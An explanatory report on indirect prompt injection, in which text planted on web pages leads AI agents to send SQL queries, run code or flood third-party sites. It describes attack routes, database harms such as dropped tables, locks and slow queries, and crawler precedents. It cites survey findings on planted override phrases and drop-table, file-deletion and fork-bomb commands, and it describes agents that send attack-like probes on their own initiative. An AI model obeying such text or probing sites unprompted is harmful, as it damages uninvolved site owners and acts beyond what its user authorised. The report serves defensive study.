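# Prompt injection in web content that makes AI agents run database queries or code on third-party sites

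## How text on a web page becomes a query or a command

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows instructions in content it was only meant to read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attack matters most when the model is part of an AI agent, which can act through tools such as a browser, a database connection or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). An agent that reads an instruction on a web page may send a database query or run code against a website whose owners have no dealings with the agent's user or the person who wrote the instruction. Researchers first described the attack systematically in 2023, but parts of it are much older than language models.

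### One stream of text for orders and pages

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as Willison (2025) defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The model can only write text, so it cannot open a page or query a database itself. Instead, the developer describes the available tools to it in text, and the model uses one by writing a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the input. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next request. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or the harness stops the loop.

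By the tenth turn, the model's input may contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, and nine requests with their results, several of which may be whole web pages written by strangers. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

With a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools agents use, and these let an agent turn a bad answer into an action. Chu adds that the harm can come from a combination of steps, even when the agent had permission to take each one. For example, an agent may be allowed to read pages and run searches, but nobody authorised it to run a search because a page told it to.

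Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of how text on a web page can become a command. The team argued that once a model retrieves outside material, anyone who can write that material can also prompt the model, remotely and without an account on the system. Until then, people had pictured prompt injection as something a user types into a chatbot. To test such remote attacks, the team built a small agent on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. Its tools could search, read the page the user had open, send a request to a web address, handle email and store notes. Every tool returned prepared material, so no request reached a real site. They also tested Bing Chat, then a new product, by opening a local page containing instructions and letting the browser's chat sidebar read it.

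The instructions steered the model in both set-ups, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed similar prompts when they were inside a web page. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it fails, so they provide little evidence of how likely it is to work. They also don't examine the effects on third-party websites. The paper has a category for attacks on availability, but it concerns the availability of the model's own service.

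Prompt injection is still possible because applications put the developer's instructions and other people's data into a single natural-language text and have no reliable way to keep the two apart (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*).

### Why a database can keep data and commands apart and a model cannot

Engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack. David C calls this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

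SQL is the standard language for reading and changing relational databases, which keep their contents in tables, and a SQL query is a command in that language. A library's online catalogue might run this one:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen';`

The query returns the title of every book in the table whose author is Austen. The visitor typed only the name, and the library's web application supplied the rest. Suppose the application pastes whatever the visitor types between the two quotation marks. A search for O'Brien will then produce an error, because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, treats "O" as the complete name, and tries to parse "Brien" as SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits this deliberately by typing valid SQL after the quotation mark, and the database executes it as part of the command. David C notes that a single input field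 can in this way expose or alter a whole database, and sometimes let the attacker run code on the database server.

The fix is to send the command and the data separately. In a parameterised query, the application first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, then sends the name. The database never parses the name as SQL, so it treats O'Brien as an ordinary surname.

Prompt injection, like SQL injection, turns data into a command. In David C's example, a recruiter's software tells a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The software has no separate channel for sending the CV because, David C writes, inside a model there is only ever the "next token" (a word or a piece of one), which the model predicts from everything that came before. Developers can put marks around outside material and train a model to give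 less weight to the text between them, but the marks are also text, and training makes the model tend to do this without guaranteeing it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

That argument from how models work proves less than it might seem to. A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to predict, nearly all the time, what an assistant would write if it ignored orders inside web pages. But the model can't guarantee this. Unlike a parameterised query, a habit acquired in training may not hold against an input that nobody has thought of yet.

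The two attacks can also be combined. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes prompt-to-SQL injection, in which text that a model reads leads it to write a harmful SQL query, and the connected software runs it. The database is working normally when it accepts the query, which is well formed, comes from a program with a valid login, and contains no stray quotation mark that would reveal the attack. Parameterised queries do not help if the model writes the command itself.

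David C suggests replacing the SQL comparison with the confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what the agent could then do. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

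### Who is involved, and whose system takes the damage

Planted text is wording that someone puts on a web page so that an AI agent will treat it as an instruction. That person need not own the page. Khodayari and colleagues sort real cases by who added the text: the site's operator, a contributor such as a company that posts a job advertisement on a jobs board, or an ordinary visitor who leaves a comment. In the last two cases, the site's owner may not know the text is there.

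The other side consists of the user, who sets the task, and the agent operator, the person or company that runs the agent and gives it its tools and permissions. The user and operator can be the same person, as when a programmer runs a coding agent on a laptop. Chhabra and colleagues point out that in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker. In indirect injection, the attacker is whoever supplied the outside material, and the user is often the last to find out. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that recommend products, states the principle that this attack violates: permission to publish something does not include authority over the agents that read it.

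Then there is the system that receives the query or the command. It can be one of three.

The database an agent queries may belong to the agent's operator, such as the customer records behind a company's support assistant. The operator chose the tools and bears the loss, so it has both the reason and the ability to tighten the permissions.

The target may be the same site that hosts the planted text. Few owners would plant an instruction that damages their own server, but a commenter might, and an agent reading the page can already use the site's search box.

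The query or command may also run on a different site from the one that hosts the planted text. The owner of that second site controls neither the agent nor the host page, has probably never seen the text, and knows only that requests are arriving from a cloud provider's address.

A third-party site here means one that belongs to neither the agent's user nor its operator, whether it hosts the injected text or is unconnected to the site that does. An agent usually has a login for its operator's database but not for third-party sites, so evidence about that database doesn't by itself show what an agent could do on a third-party site.

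### Four routes to a site's database or server

The shortest route is a direct connection, in which the agent has a tool that accepts SQL and passes it to a database under a stored username and password. The tool is often part of an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The model writes the entire query, limited only by the login's permissions. Least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, therefore matters here, since a read-only login cannot delete data. Because the connection needs a password, the database usually belongs to the agent's operator, though a firm may also connect its agent to a client's or supplier's system.

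Some sites offer a public query interface, an address where anyone can send a query in SQL or a similar language and get rows back. Open-data services do this on purpose. An agent can write the whole query without needing a password or exploiting a flaw. The site relies for protection on whatever limits it has set on a query's running time and the size of the answer.

Far more sites have only a form or a URL parameter, which is the part of a web address that carries input, such as the author's name in a catalogue search. The site's application writes the SQL, and the agent supplies a word or two. Planted text can change the command itself only if the application has a SQL injection flaw. Otherwise, the agent can only run searches that the site already offers to everyone. Those searches can still cause harm, because each one uses some of the server's capacity. An attack that uses enough capacity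 to make a site slow or unreachable is called a denial of service. To submit most search forms, an agent needs only a function that sends a plain request to any web address, like the one Greshake and colleagues gave their test agent.

The remaining route is code that sends requests. An agent with a shell or a code interpreter can write and run a short program that contacts a site once or ten thousand times in a single tool call. The code normally runs on the operator's or the user's machine, and only its requests reach the site. Code can run on the site's own server only if the site offers that as a service or has a serious flaw.

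An agent may have several of these routes available at once. A coding agent with a shell and an internet connection has at least the last three, even if no one thinks of it as a database client.

### Six conditions, followed through a harmless example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a blogger's review of a novel. Under the review, a visitor has left a comment asking any AI reading the page to check how many books by Austen the town library lists in its online catalogue. The library has no connection to the blog, the user or the agent's operator. One catalogue search does the library no harm, but the agent will run it only if six conditions are all met.

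The attack works only if the agent reads the page. The attacker cannot send the agent there and has to wait for a user whose task leads it to that review. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers could improve their odds by using search engine optimization to rank the page higher, or by choosing a page that their targets are likely to visit.

The comment also has to remain in the text after the harness converts the page. A web page's source is bulky, so a harness often gives the model a shorter version, such as plain text, simplified markup, or the accessibility tree, which is the outline of a page that browsers build for screen readers. A visible comment will probably remain in all of these, but other planted text is often lost. About 70% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page or of the server's response that a browser does not display, such as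 headers, metadata and comments in the source. These reach an agent that receives the raw source, but not one that receives only the displayed text. In Greshake and colleagues' test of Bing Chat, the instructions were in a source comment of this kind.

The model then has to follow the instruction, but it may ignore the comment or mention it in the summary as an oddity. The share of trials in which a model does what the planted text says is its compliance rate, and it can be low. The highest rate Khodayari and colleagues measured was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance fell when the agent got the page with its structure intact, which the paper attributes to the structural cues. Plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a stranger commenting under the review rather than from the reviewer or the user.

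Next, the agent needs a tool that can contact other sites, such as a browser or a function that fetches web addresses. A summariser without one can reply that it will look up Austen, but it cannot send the query.

Before sending the request, the harness may ask the user to confirm each new site, or the operator may have a list of permitted addresses that does not include the library's, which would block the request. If neither check is in place, the harness sends the request within a second or so, and the user may notice only a slightly longer wait.

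Last, the library's site has to accept the search. The catalogue might require a library card number, block automated visitors, or limit the number of searches per minute. The site might also have a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and AI agents do not consistently comply, according to earlier research that Khodayari and colleagues cite. If nothing stops the search, the library's application puts the name into its query and the database runs it, even though the person who wrote the sentence under the book review never contacted the library's server.

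An attack succeeds only if all six conditions are met, which may well protect a single agent on a single visit. But the attacker writes the comment once, and every agent that visits the page gives the attack another chance without further effort. The conditions are also not independent. A general-purpose agent with a browser and no list of permitted sites always meets two of them, because it has a tool that can send the request and no restriction on where the request can go. An experiment in which a model writes the planted request tests one condition, perhaps two. It does not show whether any real site would have received the request or what the request would have done there.

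### Search crawlers did it first

Most of this pattern existed long before language models. A search engine's crawler is a program that fetches pages, collects the links on them and fetches those in turn. In *Against the System*, an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, Zalewski (2001) tested whether crawlers would follow links that contained attacks. He put up a short page whose links carried mock attack input in their addresses and waited a few weeks. AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other crawlers fetched the page and, days later, followed the links, sending each request as written. Some also connected to ports (numbered entrances to a server) that aren't used for the web. A few crawlers skipped addresses that pointed to scripts and others avoided the unusual ports, but most of the big ones did neither.

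Zalewski showed that the attacks could be delivered, but not that they compromised any server, because he aimed them at hypothetical flaws and at ports he had prepared himself. The rest of his argument was a calculation that a page listing 10,000 random addresses, with one success in a thousand, would give an attacker ten machines without the attacker contacting any of them.

Zalewski's discussion of blame still holds up. The page's author is the obvious culprit but is hard to trace, because weeks pass between the planting of a link and the attack, and many crawlers kept no record of where they had found a link. The author might also have meant no harm, since a teaching article about web security could list such links with a warning, and crawlers would follow them anyway. Zalewski expected crawler operators to come under pressure to filter out malicious links, but he thought this was close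 to impossible because there are so many different flaws to exploit. A site could use robots.txt to shut crawlers out, but it would then disappear from search results.

*Google Bot activity abused doing SQL Injection Attacks* (Paganini, 2013) reported that in November 2013 the security firm Sucuri found it was blocking Google's IP addresses for a client because SQL injection attempts were coming from them. Sucuri confirmed that the visitor was Google's crawler. It explained that the crawler had followed links on one site that pointed to a second site and contained the attack in their URLs (Dark Reading, 2013). *Hackers trick Google bot into performing SQL injection attacks* (De Maesschalck, 2013) relayed an assessment from the technology site Ars Technica. It considered the method seriously limited because the attacker never sees the target's reply, but also a big problem for the target,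 which can hardly block Google. Zarras and Maggi (2017) later studied the abuse of crawlers for indirect attacks on websites in *Hiding Behind the Shoulders of Giants*.

An attack through a web crawler already involves all the parties: someone who plants a malicious link, a page that hosts it, a reputable program that acts as a confused deputy, and a third-party site that is harmed. Using a language model instead of a crawler changes the attack in several ways, one of which favours the defender. Crawlers followed links automatically, but the planted text has to persuade a model to follow them, and it often fails.

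The other differences between a crawler and an agent help the attacker. A crawler could only deliver an attack that someone had written out in full, whereas Greshake and colleagues found that a model may need only a goal and will work out the steps. A filter that searches pages for known attack input then has nothing to find. A crawler also could not adapt to the target's replies, but an agent's harness adds each reply to the model's text, so the model can adjust its next request. The attacker can also keep directing the agent. In one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the test agent kept fetching new instructions from a mock attacker's server. A crawler visits anonymously, while an agent may be logged in. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025), written by employees of Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection, compares this to request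 forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor has an account. Request forgery could trigger only requests that the attacker had fixed in advance, whereas an agent can work through several steps with the permissions of the person it serves.

Unlike a crawler, a language model can also send an attack that no one wrote. An agent that gets stuck on its task may try an attack-like request against a site because the request looks like a way forward, even if nothing it has read contains planted text. Such a request is an own-initiative probe. These probes complicate incident reports because, in the target's server log, they can look exactly like requests caused by planted text. The only way to tell the two apart is to check what the agent read before it sent the request. The agent's operator may have a record of this, but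 the site's owner does not.

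## What a query or command can do to a site

A request's effect on a site depends on its contents and what the site's software permits, not on why the agent sent it. This section describes harms an agent could cause, based on how databases and servers work, but not how often they occur. Most details come from the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used free relational database. Other databases have similar permissions, locks and limits, though the particulars differ.

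### Deleted and altered records

A database lets a login change or delete records only if that login has permission. At first, only a new table's owner or a superuser (an administrator who bypasses permission checks) can do anything with the table, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual. The owner can then give other logins separate permissions to read, add, change, or delete rows, or to empty the whole table. The right to drop a table, which means removing both the table and its rows, comes with ownership, and the owner can't grant it separately.

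Sites can easily give out table ownership by accident, though. The login that creates a table normally owns it, so a web application that created its own tables during installation can also drop them. If that application has a SQL injection flaw, an agent's input may run with the same rights, even though the agent has no password. Without such a flaw, an agent can delete only what the site lets its visitors delete. That may still be a lot if the agent is logged in to its user's account, where ordinary buttons remove orders, posts and files.

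Altered records can cause more trouble than deleted ones. If a query drops the table of books in a library's catalogue, every search fails and someone complains within minutes. If it changes the shelf numbers of 400 books, searches still work, and the staff find out only when readers can't find the books. By then the staff have made many legitimate changes to the same table.

People do publish instructions for agents to do this kind of damage, and Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 command-style instances on 24 hosts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts data destruction and denial of service in its highest severity class. Defenders have little information about which attempts succeed, so the class describes what the attacker intended, and a "critical" rating doesn't mean that any site lost data.

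### Locked tables

Databases use locks to keep users from making incompatible changes at the same time. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* lists which commands block which others. An ordinary read blocks very little. A command that changes or deletes rows makes anyone else who wants to change those rows wait, but others can still read them. Dropping a table, emptying it, and many changes to its structure require the strongest lock, which makes everyone else wait to use the table, even to read it.

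The wait is usually too short to notice. But a lock normally lasts until the end of the transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and a blocked query by default waits until then. Suppose an agent opens a transaction, changes the structure of the books table, and then pauses for two minutes while the model produces its next request. Every catalogue search waits for those two minutes. If the harness stops the agent but leaves the connection open, the searches keep waiting. The PostgreSQL manual warns programmers not to hold a transaction open while waiting for a user to type, and waiting for a model would cause the same problem.

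An agent can lock a table and make other readers wait only if it owns the table, has permission to empty it, or has a permission that covers locking, such as the one PostgreSQL provides for maintenance work. An agent with a read-only login can't do this, but while it runs a long read, the site's engineers can't drop the table or make major changes to its structure.

### Slow queries

A query that only reads data needs the least permission, but it can still bring a site to a halt if the database has to do too much work to answer it. For example, a query that compares every row in one table with every row in another has to consider ten billion pairs if each table has 100,000 rows.

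Each running query occupies one of a limited number of database connections. PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* gives the default maximum as typically 100, with three reserved for superusers. When the rest are in use, the server refuses new connections from everyone else. Busy sites usually run a pooler, a program that shares a small number of database connections among many requests. CYBERTEC, a company that sells PostgreSQL services, says the number of real connections behind a pooler is "often tens, not thousands". It also warns that adding connections can reduce how much work the database gets through, so raising the limit doesn't always solve the problem.

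A visitor who arrives when all the connections are busy has to wait or gets an error, even if the page they want needs only a millisecond of database time.

### An invented site with 50 connections

The number of connections in use can be estimated with a simple formula:

connections in use = queries per second × seconds per query

This is an average over a long period, and it holds even if the queries arrive irregularly.

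A hypothetical site has 50 database connections. Every hour, 10,000 agents read a web page with planted text that asks for a slow search on this site. If 1% of them obey and each sends one query that takes 30 seconds, the site receives 100 queries an hour, or about 0.028 per second. On average, these queries keep about 0.8 of the 50 connections busy, which probably nobody would notice.

If each of those 100 agents sends 100 queries instead, the site receives about 2.8 queries per second and needs about 83 connections to keep up. It has only 50, so the backlog grows as long as the agents keep coming, and the site stalls.

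If the site stops every query after 2 seconds, the same 2.8 queries per second occupy about 6 connections, leaving 44 for everyone else. Just as many agents follow the injected instructions, but each query does much less harm.

The load on the site depends as much on how many times each agent repeats the query as on how many agents obey. If all 10,000 agents obeyed and sent one query each, the site would also need 83 connections. A model that follows planted text 1% of the time but repeats the query 100 times therefore burdens the site as much as one that always obeys and sends a single query. A low compliance rate doesn't protect a site unless something also limits the number of queries. In this example, 60 queries from each obeying agent would fill all 50 connections. If the site's normal visitors already use 30 of them, 24 queries from each obeying agent would fill the rest.

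Having more readers has the same effect, and the agents don't have to coordinate. But 10,000 agents an hour is a lot for one page. With 100 an hour, only one would obey, and its 100 queries would occupy an average of 0.8 connections. Planted text under an obscure blog post is therefore unlikely to stall a site like this through the number of readers alone.

But that average can hide a short stall. If one agent runs a program that sends its 100 queries at once, the first 50 fill every connection for 30 seconds and the other 50 fill them for another 30, so the site is unusable for a minute. An agent that sends the same queries one after another uses only one connection for 50 minutes, which other visitors may never notice.

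### Retries

Software that doesn't get an answer often tries again. The harness or code the agent has written may resend a query, or the model may request the same query again. The site's own programs also retry requests to one another.

With the 2-second limit, an agent's query ends in an error. If the agent then retries each query three times, the hypothetical site needs about 22 connections instead of 6, which it can still handle. Without a time limit, retries could raise the number from 83 to 333, even if the programs sending the queries give up long before the 30 seconds are over. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't check during a query whether the program that sent it is still connected, so an abandoned query can keep running while its retry occupies another connection.

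Retries can also multiply inside a site. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, calculate that if each attempt fails with probability p and the software retries up to n times, a request takes an average of 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ attempts. With a 50% failure rate and three retries, the average is 1.875. If several programs in a chain all retry, these averages multiply, so three programs could raise the load at the end of the chain to about 6.6 times normal.

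Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services and found a much smaller increase in load. In their worst scenario, where 60% of requests failed at three of the services, the formula allowed for 10.3 times the normal load, but the simulated load reached only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues turned requests away. Retries still reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%, because they took up places in the queue that new requests needed. The simulation involved ordinary services and no AI agents, but a server has to do the same work for a retry whoever sent it.

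Programmers can reduce the problem by making software wait before it retries, and by randomising the wait so that many clients don't all retry at once. Mehan and Saluja found 113 retry settings in 23 open-source Python projects. Of these, 35 retried immediately, and only one randomised the wait.

### Request floods and runaway code

A program can overload a site by sending requests faster than the server can answer them, even if each query is quick and the program has no special permission. Searches burden the server more than visits to a home page, because it can often send everyone the same stored copy of the home page but has to run each new search.

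Code that uses up processor time or memory harms the machine it runs on, which is normally the agent's. Unit 42's taxonomy defines denial of service as running commands that may crash the environment hosting the AI. Such a crash harms the agent's operator or user, but might not harm a third-party site. The site's server is harmed only when the code runs there, for example on a site that hosts online notebooks or programming contests.

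Databases are a partial exception, because a query can use a lot of memory. CYBERTEC notes that PostgreSQL allocates working memory for each operation on each connection, so a few dozen heavy queries might use up the memory before the connections run out. By default, any login can also create temporary tables, which take up space. A login that can only read the site's tables is safer than one that can change them, but it can still overload the server.

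### Posts, accounts and bills

An agent can also cause harm through requests that the site handles as its owner intended. It can register accounts, post reviews, or reserve restaurant tables with only the access that the site gives to any visitor or to the agent's user. If the agent is logged in as its user, it could post a false review under the name of a real customer with years of genuine orders, and staff would have little reason to suspect the review.

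The harm here is mostly lost staff time. If the 100 obeying agents in the invented example each create one account an hour, and an employee needs two minutes to check and remove each account, the site needs more than three people working full-time to keep up. 100 registrations an hour would add very little load to the server.

Cloud providers often charge for computing time, data sent, or the amount of data a query reads. A site that automatically adds servers when traffic rises may stay fast during a flood of queries, and the owner may learn about the attack only from the bill. If each query cost one cent, the 10,000 queries an hour from the earlier example would cost the owner $100 an hour, or $2,400 a day.

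### What remains after the requests stop

| Harm | Access the agent needs | After the requests stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered records | Permission to change the data, a SQL injection flaw, or a user's account | The damage remains until someone restores or corrects the data |
| Locked tables | Ownership of the table, or permission to empty or lock it | The wait ends when the transaction ends |
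| Slow queries | Permission to read, or a public search form | The connections become free when the queries finish |
| Request floods | None beyond a visitor's | The site usually recovers, but retries can prolong the stall |
| Code that exhausts a server | Permission to run code there, or a serious flaw | The program may keep running until someone stops it |
| Unwanted posts and accounts | A visitor's or user's normal access | They remain until staff remove them |
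| Metered bills | None beyond a visitor's | New charges stop, but the owner still owes the old ones |

A database can undo a transaction's changes by rolling it back, but only before the transaction is committed. After that, the site usually needs a backup. If the last backup ran at midnight and an agent drops a table at four in the afternoon, restoring the backup recovers the table but not the sixteen hours of changes since then, unless the database also kept a log of them. Altered records are harder to repair, since restoring the old table would also undo legitimate changes. If the agent's login can also delete the backups, the site may have no copy to restore.

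An overloaded site loses no stored data, but it doesn't always recover on its own. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could answer 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Its clients gave up on a request after 9 seconds and retried up to three times. The load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

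This happens because of the clients' time limit. When more than about 90 requests are in the queue, a new one waits over 9 seconds for its turn, and by then the client has given up and sent another. The server spends its time on abandoned requests while the retries keep the queue full. Without retries, the same queue would eventually drain. In the simulation, the server also recovered quickly when the researchers limited new requests to 8 a second.

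*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a separate model, where the system recovers from a small surge but stays congested after a larger one, even once demand has fallen below capacity. Alvaro and colleagues' server was already running at 95% of its capacity, and a site with more spare capacity would be harder to push into this state. If it does happen, retries from ordinary visitors' software may keep the site down long after the agents have left. The staff then have to turn some of those visitors away until the queue clears.

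### Why the source is hard to trace

The site's log typically records when a request arrived, what was requested, and the address it came from. That address belongs to the agent's machine, or to a cloud provider or other intermediary that passes on its traffic. The person who planted the text doesn't appear in the log because they connected only to the host page, perhaps weeks earlier. The log may not identify the host page either. When someone clicks a link, their browser often sends the address of the page they came from, but an agent's tool can send a request without that information.

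To find the source of the injected text, the site's staff could ask the cloud provider which customer used the IP address, then ask that customer, the agent operator, what the agent had read before it sent the request. If the operator kept a record, it might identify the host page, whose owner might know who added the text. The search fails if any of them has deleted the record or refuses to share it. If the agent ran on a user's laptop, the only record may be on that laptop.

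Finding the page that hosts a planted text doesn't always reveal who wrote it. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey, 78.4% of planted texts were in a site's own content, so the site's owner would be the obvious person to ask. Another 20.1% were in material other people had placed on a platform, and 1.4% were in user interactions such as comments. These figures cover all planted text, most of which has nothing to do with databases.

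Blocking the address is easier than tracing the source, but it can also block uninvolved users. Thousands of users may share an agent operator's addresses, and most of their agents may never have read the planted text. Sucuri's client had the same problem in 2013, when blocking the attack meant blocking Google's crawler. If the requests come from users' own computers, each address may send only a few, and the site's staff may not realise that the requests have a common cause.

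When an agent's query harms its operator's own database, the operator can more easily trace the cause. It can keep both the database's log and the agent's record, and compare the times to find out which page the agent read just before it sent the query.

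## What surveys of the live web have found

Some live web pages tell AI agents to delete databases or files, but such pages are rare. In the published examples, the system at risk is nearly always the one the agent runs on or is connected to. The evidence comes from five reports published in 2026, one by a mostly academic team and four by companies. None of them documents a visiting agent carrying out a destructive instruction, so they don't show what damage these pages do.

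### A search through 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues made the largest count, examining about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages a month. That half held 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.org).

Running a trained detector over that many pages would have taken too much computing power, so the team searched for phrases. It gathered known phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make a list of 3,963. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses and can therefore find servers that no web page links to.

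These searches found 31,206 matches, many of them in articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected the groups, and checked the rest one by one. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a machine, so a tutorial that quoted an attack didn't count. In Common Crawl, more than half of the matches failed this test. The team automatically kept matches in response headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page, because it thought such words were very unlikely to be there unless they were meant as instructions to a machine.

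The reviewers confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common planted text is, because the team searched Censys and Shodan specifically for matching pages. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages had planted text, or about one page in 124,000. These pages were on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

Much of this text repeats the same few sentences. The team grouped instances that differed in only a few words into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all instances. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

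### Counting pages and counting hosts

The number of hosts can differ greatly from the number of pages. One template, which asks for a story on some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only 2 hosts. Another, which asks the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts. Whoever manages a server can add a header to all its pages with one setting, so thousands of instances may come from one person's decision. For text added this way, the number of hosts is a better guide to how many people are planting it. On a jobs board, the number of pages is more useful, since hundreds of advertisers may each have planted their own text on a single host.

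Counting hosts instead of instances also affects who seems to be responsible. Most instances are in the site's own content, and only 1.8% of those in Common Crawl were in comments and other user interactions. But that 1.8% was spread over 81 of the 285 affected hosts, so on more than a quarter of them the text probably came from a visitor.

Planted text was less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites will seldom encounter it. But the text stays up for a long time. The team searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those from a year earlier already contained planted text.

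### Commands to delete tables and files

The class that Khodayari and colleagues call command injection is closest to this report's subject. They found 157 instances of it, about 1% of the total, on 141 pages. Even if all 141 pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 8.5 million.

Some of these texts instruct the model to run a SQL query that drops a table of users and everything in the database that depends on it. Others call for a shell command that deletes files with administrator rights. Still others instruct the model to copy SQL into its answer. This is ordinary SQL injection delivered through the model, and it can do damage only if another program pastes the answer into a database command. The team reports a single total of 157 for database and shell commands, so fewer than 157 target databases.

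The texts are crude. All 157 instruct the model to abandon its task, but only 22 also use jailbreak language, which tries to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions. Only four claim authority or urgency. A command that names a table also has no effect if the database has no table of that name.

Khodayari and colleagues list customer-support agents as the target of this class of injection, since these agents may have access to customer data and internal systems. They inferred the target from reading the texts. The inference seems shaky because a support assistant mostly reads customers' messages and its own company's documents. The most likely reader of a stranger's web page is a scraper, a program that collects page content in bulk.

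### Text that protects a page from AI

Much of the text in the survey seems meant to keep AI away or detect it. The team sorted instances by what whoever wrote them seemed to want, and one instance could go in several classes.

| What the text tries to do | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
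| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Make an AI reveal itself in its reply | 2,499 | 2,316 | 228 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Lure an AI into a revealing action (honeypot) | 598 | 41 | 18 |
| Make the model change or delete itself | 263 | 212 | 28 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 | 141 | 24 |
| Remove the model's restrictions | 32 | 8 | 5 |
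| Reveal secrets | 13 | 10 | 10 |

To spot automated applicants, an employer may write in a job advertisement that any AI writing an application should begin it with a certain phrase. A honeypot works similarly, but its instruction is to do something a human visitor would have no reason to do, such as contact a particular server.

Khodayari and colleagues class garbage output as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,593 of the 2,042 hosts must have both. In one text in the paper, the writer asks the model to return random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their intellectual property. The writer is presumably annoyed about scraping and has no interest in breaking into anything.

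Some of the destructive commands may also be meant to protect data. The paper's examples of data protection include a notice that forbids training on the page and then tells the model to delete itself. The paper doesn't show how many of the 157 destructive commands also fall into the defensive classes, so readers can't tell how many are attacks and how many are attempts to keep AI off a page.

### Unit 42's severity scale and cases

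Unit 42 worked from its telemetry, the data that a security company's products and scanners collect. Its article sorts planted text into four levels of severity:

- Low covers pranks and simple anti-scraping messages, including one that tells the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times.
- Medium is for text that tries to bias a judgement, for example by getting a hiring system to call a candidate extremely qualified.
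- High covers scams and unauthorised payments.
- Critical covers attacks on the underlying systems, such as deleting data, crashing a machine or extracting confidential information.

The scale is based on intent rather than success. One of the critical cases is a single hidden line that tells the agent to "delete your database". Unit 42 warns that a privileged agent could lose data by obeying it. The agent would have to decide which database to delete and how.

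In another critical case, a page with a message against scraping includes instructions for the agent to erase its entire file system and start a fork bomb, a program that keeps launching copies of itself until the machine can't run anything else. Unit 42 labels this case both data destruction and denial of service, though the target is the scraper's own system.

The most common intent in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting scam content past an AI moderator (9.5%). The share for data destruction is far higher than the 1% in Khodayari and colleagues' survey. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because Unit 42 might count an order to delete training data as data destruction, while Khodayari and colleagues put such orders in a separate class. But adding that whole class to their destructive commands still gives only 2.7%.

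The rest of the gap probably comes from the samples. A security company's products are likely to encounter more malicious pages than an archive of the general web contains. The academic survey also includes thousands of copies of the random-numbers text, which lower every other category's share. The samples differ in other ways too. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of planted text was in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible instances, or 1.5%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages are based on, so the 14.2% could represent a dozen pages or a thousand.

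Palo Alto Networks sells products that block such pages and recommends them in the article, so it has a reason to make the threat look serious. The article describes attackers as "actively" weaponising the technique. Its main example is a scam advertisement with 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

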